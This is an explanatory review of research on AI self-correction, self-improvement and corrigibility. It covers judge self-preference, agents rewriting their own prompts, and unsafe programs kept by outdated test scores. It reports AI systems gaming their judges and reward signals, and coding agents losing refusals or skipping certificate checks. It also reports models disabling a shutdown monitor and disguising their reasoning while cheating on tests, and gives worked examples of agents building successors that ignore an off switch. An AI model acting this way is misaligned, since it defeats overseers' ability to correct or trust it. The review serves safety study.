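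Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that some of models' preference for their own output is error. They asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass particular unit tests, then checked the answers against the actual test results. Eight of the twelve were clearly more likely to mistake failing code for passing code when it was their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake 1.8 times as often with its own code as with code by unrelated models, and GPT-5 made it 20 times as often. GPT-5, whose verdicts were 97 per cent accurate overall, has such a high ratio partly because it judged other models' code so well.

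If a model misread the task when it wrote the code, it may misread it the same way when it judges the result. This would explain why even a precise question with a definite answer doesn't remove the bias.

Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of different judges reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. According to earlier research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Adding more judges may therefore do little to reduce the bias if they all resemble the model they are judging.

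### When the score improves and the answer doesn't

A judge's bias does more damage when a model repeatedly revises its work to raise that judge's score. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested models that translated sentences, then criticised and rewrote their translations up to ten times. A model kept a rewrite only if it scored the new version higher than the old one.

GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were as a sentence about four rats without diabetes that had developed it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is worst, GPT-4 and a human rater both scored the translation −11. GPT-4 then rewrote it twice, replacing "At this point" with "Presently" and "he added" with "he elaborated". The mistranslation remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now scored its own translation 0.

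A rewrite can score higher because it is better or because its errors are harder for the judge to detect, and the rule for keeping rewrites doesn't distinguish the two. Over ten rounds of Yoruba translation, the average gap between GPT-4's scores and the human rater's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and the gap for Gemini grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. Only one person rated them, marking 50 examples from each stage, but an automatic comparison with reference translations also showed no measurable improvement.

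This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. It also happens when models train on the judge's verdicts. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a study of self-play, in which a model trains by interacting with itself. The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy measured against a hidden set of correct answers stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, as did a strict panel of three.

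Another system in that review, MASS, used a single model to do the work, evaluate it and improve the system. Its scores rose when models did the grading but stayed flat on two benchmarks that ran and tested its output. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a 2026 study in which a system's scores rose under its rule for accepting updates while outside measures of correctness fell.

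### Training the corrector and the judge

Models can learn to correct their own errors if their corrections are graded reliably. Zhang cites two 2025 studies, by Kumar and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to check and correct their answers. If the reward depends on known correct answers, a model gets less reward when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, so it can learn when to leave an answer alone.

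A model trained this way may later correct itself without outside help, which is a counterexample to the claim that self-correction can't work. But it learns this skill from outside feedback during training, so the skill may not extend to questions where nobody can supply correct answers, such as how to weigh one value against another.

A separate program can also learn when revision is worthwhile. Zhang trained such programs to determine from a model's first answer whether the model should revise it. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81 per cent with its first answers, 72 per cent when it always revised, and 86 per cent when the program determined whether it revised. The same approach failed for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning. Always revising raised that model's accuracy from 56 to 84 per cent, but with the program it stayed at 56 per cent.

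Better judges could reduce self-bias too. Xu and colleagues found less of it in larger models and in models given accurate outside feedback, and the feedback actually improved the output. Some researchers now train the judge as well as the model it supervises. This can help if the judge learns from cases with known answers, but a judge that learns only from its own verdicts may become more confident in the errors it already makes.

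There is also a theoretical limit on how good a judge can be. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects every proposed change to an agent. If a proposed successor can work out what the gate will decide about it, someone could design it to perform badly if accepted and well if rejected. The gate would then either approve a change for the worse or turn down an improvement.

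No gate that always gives an answer can avoid this, however intelligent it is, if successors can depend on its decision. Reliable gates may still be possible in more limited settings, where designers can restrict what a successor can compute or learn about the gate. The result also doesn't show that such perverse successors would be common. But a system that keeps training against the same judge has many chances to learn how that judge decides, and the GPT-4 translations show that it can exploit the judge's mistakes without being designed to.

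## AI agents that rewrite their own instructions or code

An AI agent can change its behaviour without retraining its model, because most agents also run on written instructions and program code that the model can edit like any other file. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts. A system prompt is the text a model reads before a conversation, and it describes what the model is and how it should behave.

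Every run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopted or rejected it. It repeated this until it declared itself finished or reached a limit, usually 20 versions. Some runs set no goal, some asked the model to make itself happier, and some asked it to make itself better, leaving it to decide what "better" meant. Each model did three runs of each kind, 54 in total.

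The table shows how many of the three runs ended with the model declaring itself finished, and what share of its drafts it rejected overall.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4% |

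The Claude models stopped rewriting themselves in all 18 of their runs, usually within three versions. GPT-4o stopped in one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one of the other eight continue past the limit, and GPT-4o was still rewriting itself at version 101.

The models that kept revising did so in different ways. GPT-4o swapped one grand adjective for another, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", and described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward. When Gemini tried to become happier, it renamed itself the Weaver, then the Gardener because a tapestry doesn't grow, then the Resonance because gardening felt like a burden. Like the academic trading contracts with the dean, it preferred each new version to the last, yet a few versions later it was the Weaver again.

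### Did the edits improve the answers?

Stopping early makes sense only if further edits wouldn't have helped. To test this, Stroganov took edits from the runs in which models were trying to improve. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, using the prompts from before and after the edit. Using the old prompt, it then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

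| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

These 76 comparisons leave out Gemini, which was no longer available. Most of the Claude models' successes came from their first edit, when the old prompt was empty. Only six comparisons involved their later edits. The new prompt won two, the old prompt won two, and two were undecided. Across all five models, a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

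GPT-5.1's edits to its prompts often made its answers worse by its own earlier standard. The prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and when GPT-5.1 judged the answers, it often preferred the shorter, more concrete ones it had given before. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. It changed its choice every time the order of the answers changed, so it may not have been able to recognise real differences. Stroganov also compared only neighbouring versions, so many small changes could have added up to a large one without being detected.

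None of the models allowed for chance in their own tests. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and found none that mentioned that an apparent improvement might be noise, and no model repeated a test. Suppose a draft is slightly worse than the current prompt and loses 60 per cent of comparisons with it. A model that compares each draft once will adopt about eight of 20 such drafts, while one that compares each draft 25 times and goes with the majority will adopt about three. A model trying to improve therefore has its own reason to correct this flaw, but it must detect it first.

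### Values in the prompts

The values that models wrote into their prompts were more stable than the wording. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, and were there from the first version. Helpfulness appeared in most runs of every model except GPT-4o, which expressed it in only four of its nine runs. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value.

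However, in 22 of the 54 runs, models dropped language about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that they had used in an earlier prompt. When models were trying to become better, an average of 99 per cent of their prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31 per cent when they were trying to become happier.

The values may have stayed stable because the same trained model wrote every draft and could reintroduce a value it tends to write about, rather than because it approved of the values at each revision. Stroganov found some support for this by asking five of the models about their values without self-editing. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers. This resembles the way a chain of learners returns to the prior they share.

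All the runs also started from the same empty prompt. To find out whether honesty is an attractor, researchers would have to start some runs from a prompt that recommends flattery or lying and see whether the model removed that advice.

The study provides more evidence about what models write than about how they behave, because its only test of behaviour was the comparison of answers. A model can praise honesty in its prompt and still mislead people. The study is also small, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Stroganov wrote the paper with Claude's help and discloses this as a possible source of bias.

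### Stepping back from a plan

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) examined whether more capable models would be more likely to reconsider their preferences. They argued that an agent doing a long task needs to "step back" from a plan when reconsidering it would change what the agent does next. An agent that learns to do this generally might also step back from its highest goals. If its good behaviour depended on never examining those goals, it could suddenly become misaligned.

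One study used quadratic equations to test whether models can reconsider their approach while solving a problem. The models started by factoring and had to switch to the quadratic formula when that failed. The researchers interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether they should change approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes just before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

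To test preferences, Lucassen and colleagues asked the models to choose between pairs of cards in the game Dominion, then looked for circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When shown a circle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 said yes every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The researchers say "preference instability" increased with capability, meaning that GPT-4 was more willing to revise its preferences on reflection, even though they were more consistent to begin with.

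The comparison covers two models that are now very old, and GPT-4 only said that it would remove the circles in its preferences. Nobody checked which preference it would drop or whether its later choices would be consistent. Stroganov's experiment is the closest later test among these studies. Its models could have rewritten their stated values completely but mostly wrote down familiar ones. They weren't doing a long task that might have led them to question a goal, so the main worry remains untested. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, research on systems that reuse revised methods of improvement has focused more on gains in ability than on whether behavioural constraints persist.

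### Coding agents that keep their old versions

Agents that rewrite code can measure their progress more easily because they can run the result. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits its own program and then tests the new version on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must first prove that a change will help.

The agent looks at its past failures, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive. The system then chooses another version from the archive to edit, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most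 of the work, didn't change.

Every version in the archive has some chance of being the next one to be edited, so one bad edit doesn't ruin all later versions. A variant of the system that always edited its latest version did worse. Ren and colleagues trace the older idea of undoing self-modifications to Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s on an algorithm that reversed changes to an agent's policy if they did not lead to faster gains in reward.

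The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the rules for keeping and choosing versions of itself, so its mistakes can't damage those rules. The paper describing it assumes that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at improving itself. This seems reasonable for a coding agent, but a high score on programming problems doesn't show that the agent will act safely.

### Old scores that protect an unsafe program

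An archive can also preserve a flaw if its scores are outdated. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must check for permission before they act. An AI model repeatedly edited each program to make it cheaper to run, while the researchers recorded every action it took.

One program saved money by remembering that a user had permission and checking again only if the version number of the user's access token changed. This was safe until the researchers added a rule that let a user's permission depend on someone else's. If that other person lost access, the user's version number stayed the same, and the cheaper program went on acting without permission. The original program was still correct because it checked the user's current permission every time.

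The researchers tested this in 48 editing histories, using selection methods from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, OpenEvolve. They introduced the new rule after eight rounds. When the system still ranked programs by their old scores, it kept choosing the same unsafe programs through round 100 in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct program. In one of them, the chosen program had an old score of about 0.108 but scored 0 on the new tests, while correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 went unused.

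The researchers ran a matched comparison for 60 rounds, updating the scores in one copy of each history and keeping the old scores in the other. With the old scores, 22 of the 48 final programs were unsafe and seven were fully correct. With the updated scores, all 48 were correct on the original tests. In the history just described, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the AI had written any new code.

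Three of the 48 were still unsafe on separate tests with more complicated sequences of events. One program stored a permission for each request but only one version number for all of them, so checking one request made an outdated permission for another look current. Updating the scores can't reveal a flaw like this if the tests don't cover it.

Which programs the system rechecks also matters. In another experiment, the system ran unsafe programs 132 times out of 432, and rechecking only the program that the AI would edit next did not change this. Rechecking programs before running them reduced the number to zero on the original tests.

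### When every replacement fails

A system may keep running a program after detecting that the program has failed its tests. Suppose the system adopts a replacement only if it passes the same tests. If all the proposed replacements fail, the failed program stays in use.

Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with one that returns to the original program when everything else fails. Both rules received the same failed programs and the same proposed replacements. In 14 cases, all the replacements failed too. The first rule left an unsafe program running in all 14, while the second restored a safe one each time.

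In 346 rounds of a longer experiment, a system ran an unsafe program after full testing had begun. Each time, the program and both proposed replacements had failed the tests, and the system had kept the previous round's code unchanged. All but one of these cases involved Qwen3 Coder, which was worse at repairing programs than the other AI editors in that experiment.

Returning to the original version doesn't help if a new rule has made it unsafe too. A system can instead run any earlier version that passes the current tests, and pause if none does. In 24 histories where a new rule invalidated every existing program, the AI wrote a correct replacement within two rounds, and pausing prevented unsafe actions in the meantime.

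The system must also decide whether the AI should edit the failed program or the original. In a test that started from 42 failed programs, three AI editors had six rounds to produce safe ones. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the failed version, compared with one when they worked from the original. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, left at most one unsafe program whichever version they edited.

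A likely reason is that the failed program contains a bad assumption that is easy to overlook. For example, one program checked whether a user's saved consent had expired and how many uses remained, but not whether the user had since withdrawn it. To repair that program, the AI has to notice the missing check. The original program asks for consent every time, so the AI only has to keep that step.

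These failures occur when the system selects a program. The AI may have written a correct program, and the tests may have identified it, but the system still has to select it. If no program passes, the system needs a safe default. The system can run one version while the AI edits another, so the best program to run doesn't have to be the best one to edit.

The unsafe programs usually entered the system because they looked like improvements. When the AI edited consent programs to reduce costs, 60 of the 61 changes that made a safe program unsafe also made it cheaper. With full testing from the start, all 288 final programs were correct and still cost about 43 per cent less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. With lighter testing at first, the average saving was 61 per cent, but only 193 of the programs were correct.

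All these experiments used artificial tasks, and most started with a correct program. The researchers also let AI models edit an agent's instructions for simulated airline and retail conversations. Repeated editing did not make the agent more likely to propose unauthorised actions in these conversations.

### Drift through experience

Agents can become less safe even if the rules stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save summaries of strategies from its past attempts. With these summaries in its instructions, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of harmful programming requests, down from 99.4 per cent, although the underlying model hadn't changed. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

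Agents can also learn shortcuts from experience. To test this, researchers wrote records of past cases in which an action had received good feedback, then gave models a new case where the same action would be wrong. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one example, a medical agent that had received good feedback for reassuring people told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In another, a customer service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for.

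Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models wrote and reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76 per cent of cases. When the agents searched for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones about 93 per cent of the time.

More training may not remove a flaw once later versions have inherited it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit both an agent and its own procedure for improving the agent. Some training tasks involved websites with untrusted security certificates, and the system responded by adding an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more training on clean tasks. The clean tasks may have given the system no reason to remove the instruction.

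### Which of these flaws did the agents endorse?

The clearest case of an agent endorsing its own flaw is one that offers refunds the business doesn't want. If the agent judges its policy by customer feedback, it has good reason to approve a successor that also offers them. Testing the policy more carefully won't correct the flaw, because the flaw is in what the agent measures.

GPT-5.1 endorsed its longer prompts only in a weak sense. It approved each edit at the time, but often preferred its earlier answers in blind comparisons. GPT-4o also approved its endless rewording, but showed no preference for the results in blind comparisons. Better testing might lead either model to stop, without any change in its values.

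The systems kept the unsafe permission programs only because of how they handled old scores and failed replacements. They had accepted the programs under the old rules but no longer had any reason to run them. In the 22 histories with outdated scores, the program would have failed a new test. In the 346 rounds where every replacement failed, the program had already failed the tests, and the system kept it because nobody had specified a safe alternative. The instruction to skip certificate checks may have persisted for a different reason, since the system may never have tested whether it was still useful.

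## Whether deferring to human judgement lets errors be corrected

An agent that judges itself by customer feedback, and so offers refunds the business doesn't want, could correct its policy if it cared what the business thought. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general proposal in reply to Yudkowsky's warning that bad priors and decision rules can survive self-improvement. Christiano said designers can either work out the right prior, decision rule and values in advance and build an agent that will keep them, or build an agent that defers to what people say or would endorse after reflection. The second agent treats its starting settings as provisional. If people would reject a prior that leaves it open to Pascal's mugging, the agent has a reason to replace that prior, unlike an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

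Christiano preferred to build an agent that defers to people. Designers will need ways to make an AI defer about values anyway, and he thought the same methods would work for priors and decision rules. He knew of no convincing example in which such an agent would go wrong because of its provisional settings.

Yudkowsky described a designer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging. The designer gives an AI a simple prior and a utility function that adds up everyone's welfare, because both seem to describe roughly how people decide. The AI behaves sensibly in training, but once it is powerful, tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate its decisions. Yudkowsky thought an AI that learned to predict human judgements might fail in the same way, because adding up welfare could be the simplest summary of the judgements it had seen.

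### Why rough deference might be enough

Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* calls an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He expects such an agent to improve. Most agents, he argues, want successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseers' preferences will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants successors that share the overseers' preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseers would like it to know them better. It will therefore help remove any fault it notices that stops them getting what they want.

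If this is right, corrigible designs form an attractor, so designers only need to get close enough for the agent to start helping. Christiano compares the agent's revisions to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a small misstep does little harm.

The argument depends on whether deference itself lasts. Suppose each revision removes half of an agent's remaining error about what its overseers want. After ten revisions, only 0.1 per cent of the error is left. Now suppose each revision also halves the agent's willingness to accept correction, so that the first removes 1/2 of the remaining error, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. The share of the original error that never goes away is

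$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots\approx0.29.$$

Christiano says that his argument is informal and that some small changes to a mind would stop it being corrigible. He also limits the argument to agents that act on their overseers' present preferences, which include a preference for being able to switch the agent off. An agent that accepts correction only because this serves its long-term goals will become an adversary if those goals differ even slightly from the overseers'. This is a problem for the suggestion in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that a superintelligence might see the value of keeping people's trust and so accept constraints it could overcome. It might stop accepting them once it no longer needed that trust.

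### Faults that do not show up in tests

A corrigible agent can report a fault only if it recognises the fault, which it may be unable to do if its judgement is faulty. Christiano replies that the agent only needs to predict that people don't want it to lie and do want the off button to work. He thinks these predictions are easy, and that more capable agents will make them more reliably. An agent clever enough to plan a deception can probably tell that the victim would object.

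That is a good answer for deliberate deception, but some faults involve no deception. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen compares AI developers to people building a new kind of cargo ship who can test it only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI might face its equivalent of the storm after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does.

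For example, an AI might behave well because it seeks the approval of an imagined overseer, whom it consults only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. As it learns, it will consult the overseer less often, and eventually never. Early tests wouldn't reveal this, and the AI might not foresee it either. Gillen argues that an honest AI, like its developers, has to guess how future learning will change it. The developers may also hide the problem from themselves by training the AI not to show a bad behaviour, which can remove the evidence without removing the cause.

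Gillen accepts that better tools for examining AI systems would catch more faults, but he expects developers to run out of visible problems before they have solved the important ones. He thinks this approach is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining ways a well-tested design could still go wrong, and he admits that this might make far-fetched faults seem too likely. I think he gives good reasons not to trust an AI just because it passes its tests, but not enough to justify being almost certain of failure.

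Max Harms, who proposed in *0. CAST* (2024) that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal, now agrees with much of this criticism. He had expected almost-corrigible AIs to help developers make them fully corrigible. He now stresses that a small change to an AI's code can greatly change how it responds to correction, and that making an AI slightly more corrigible might require a completely different design. He has also withdrawn his mathematical definition of corrigibility, because an AI could score well on it by ruining the world. He still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole.

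### Why an indifferent agent drops its off switch

Even an agent that accepts correction today may build a successor that doesn't. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied this with an AI that should shut down when its programmers press a button. The AI has one utility function for normal work, $U_N$, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. The AI will try to prevent the press if shutting down is worth too little, and to cause it if shutting down is worth too much.

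Stuart Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI indifferent to the button. If nobody presses it, the AI receives $U_N$. If somebody does, the AI receives

$$U_S+E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed}]-E[U_S\mid\text{pressed}],$$

where each $E$ is an average given the AI's first action. The added terms make the two cases equally valuable on average, so the AI gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

Suppose the AI is writing software for construction machinery. Software that ignores the button yields 100 units of normal utility, while software that obeys it takes slightly more work and yields 99. If somebody presses the button, $U_S$ is −1,000 when the machines keep going and 0 when they stop. The adjustment is 1,100 for the disobedient software and 99 for the obedient software. The AI expects 100 from the first and 99 from the second, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it writes the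 disobedient software. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI will never accept any loss of utility, however small, to preserve its shutdown behaviour in the systems it builds or in its own rewritten code.

If the AI lost nothing by obeying, it would approve either kind of software. For this reason, Armstrong has described most indifference designs as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. In one later design, an agent could build a subagent that kept pursuing the old goal, and then obediently switch itself off. He considered a patch that would give the agent no credit for what the subagent achieved, but noted that the agent would still lose nothing by building the subagent.

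Indifference can also make an agent press its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent will receive 10 units if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 units. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this. They were less hopeful about fixing the loss of shutdown behaviour in successors, because the adjustment that removes the agent's interest in the button also compensates it for building disobedient machines.

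### When the agent thinks it knows better

Another approach is to leave the agent unsure what people want. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, such an agent lets a person switch it off because the person's decision is evidence about its goal.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people would want it and −10 if they wouldn't, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The overseer judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people would want the plan, going ahead is worth 2 on average and letting the overseer decide is worth 5, so it defers. If it is 99 per cent sure, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 8.9. In this example, the agent stops deferring when its confidence exceeds the overseer's accuracy.

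Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how an agent that can learn its true goal by watching people may prefer to learn all it can and then act without them. This does no harm if the agent learns correctly, but if it interprets the evidence by a faulty rule, it may become confident in the wrong goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

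One reply is that a good reasoner would treat people's unexpected alarm as a sign that it had overlooked some hypothesis about what they want. That would help an agent that had misread people's wishes, but the AI that drugs people may have predicted their alarm and still count only their later satisfaction.

Christiano's agent avoids this problem because it shuts down when its overseer wants it to, whether or not it learns anything from her decision. But ordinary learning could change what it wants. For example, an AI that adopts its overseer's attitudes might learn how much she loves a friend and come to care about him too. If it then resolved to obey her unless she tried to hurt him, it would have a reason to resist any update that would remove the exception.

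Learning could change any goal in this way, as defenders of corrigibility point out. But the argument that corrigibility is an attractor depends on the agent correcting such changes, and this change gives it a reason not to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that no result yet settles whether corrigibility is an attractor.

### Building deference into successors

More recent designs try to make agents preserve deference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts almost any goal into one under which the agent accepts updates from approved sources. Suppose an agent has to reach a target but may receive a shutdown signal on the way. Going straight there scores 10 if the agent refuses the signal and 5 if it accepts, while making a detour to disable the signal scores 9. Under the new goal, the agent scores each route as if it would refuse the signal, then adds a small bonus, say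 0.1, for accepting. Going straight and accepting now scores 10.1, and the detour scores at most 9.1.

The agent optimizes only the score for its present action, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later. It also receives that score after choosing the action but before carrying it out, so editing its goal would come too late to raise that score.

To protect successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that lacks this property or wouldn't pass it on. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain, so the agent would give up all its other gains to avoid it, whereas the indifferent AI wouldn't give up one unit for obedient machinery. Hudson proves that the property then passes from each agent to the next, assuming someone already knows which actions create unacceptable successors. Hudson suggests approximating this set of actions as training a neural network on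 an incorrigible goal, but that might miss an agent that rewrites its own prompt, as Stroganov's models did.

Hudson also tested the method by describing the new goal to three language models, including Kimi-K2.5. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1 per cent under the new one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 92 per cent of the time, so the method didn't remove the flaw, but it made the models much less likely to interfere with people who might correct it. The experiment didn't test whether models would pass this behaviour on to successors.

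In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives agents a small set of safety values instead of trying to specify everything people care about. For agents that create copies of themselves, he proves a limit on the probability of violating any of his safety conditions. The limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its values and how well it plans, so designers would need to know that later copies were still accurate enough. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a 2026 study in which alignment-related outcomes shifted over even a limited series of updates.

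### Whose judgement counts

An agent that reliably accepts correction may still do harm if the people correcting it have bad aims. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes its ideal agent in short scenes. The agent checks whether it could put a rusty nail back before removing it, and when its principal, the person it serves, tells it to kick a puppy, it asks why. But it obeys when the principal tells it to set up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent. Hudson warns that people could use approved channels to turn an AI towards private interests, and suggests that regulation or oversight bodies might limit who can make which changes.

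Sometimes no single person should have the final say. As a commenter on Christiano's essay points out, an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties can't accept correction from either of them alone. It could answer to a court, but people would have to design one that both parties trusted.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 makes models' judgement subject to human oversight, and Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above a model's autonomy.

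Human judgement is also flawed, and even trained philosophers don't reliably remove these flaws by reflecting. An AI could instead defer to what people would endorse if they had more time, knew more and reasoned better. But nobody can observe this idealised reflection, so the AI has to predict it. An AI that is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging might assume that a wise person adds up all expected welfare, and conclude that this person would pay the mugger. Its prediction would then repeat its original flaw. If its definition of wisdom is also fixed, like that of DiGiovanni's AI, it may never correct the prediction.

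An AI that defers to what people actually say doesn't have to predict what they would endorse on reflection, but people may not object until the damage is done. Designers could combine the two approaches by letting the AI propose what it predicts people would endorse, while real people keep the power to refuse. Designers would then have to stop the AI from influencing that decision. Gillen notes that an AI helping to design its next version could have a strong incentive to let people make certain mistakes. Harms's proposal includes a strict preference against manipulating people. To rely on it, designers would need to define manipulation roughly correctly from the start, because an AI with the wrong definition could influence the people meant to correct it.
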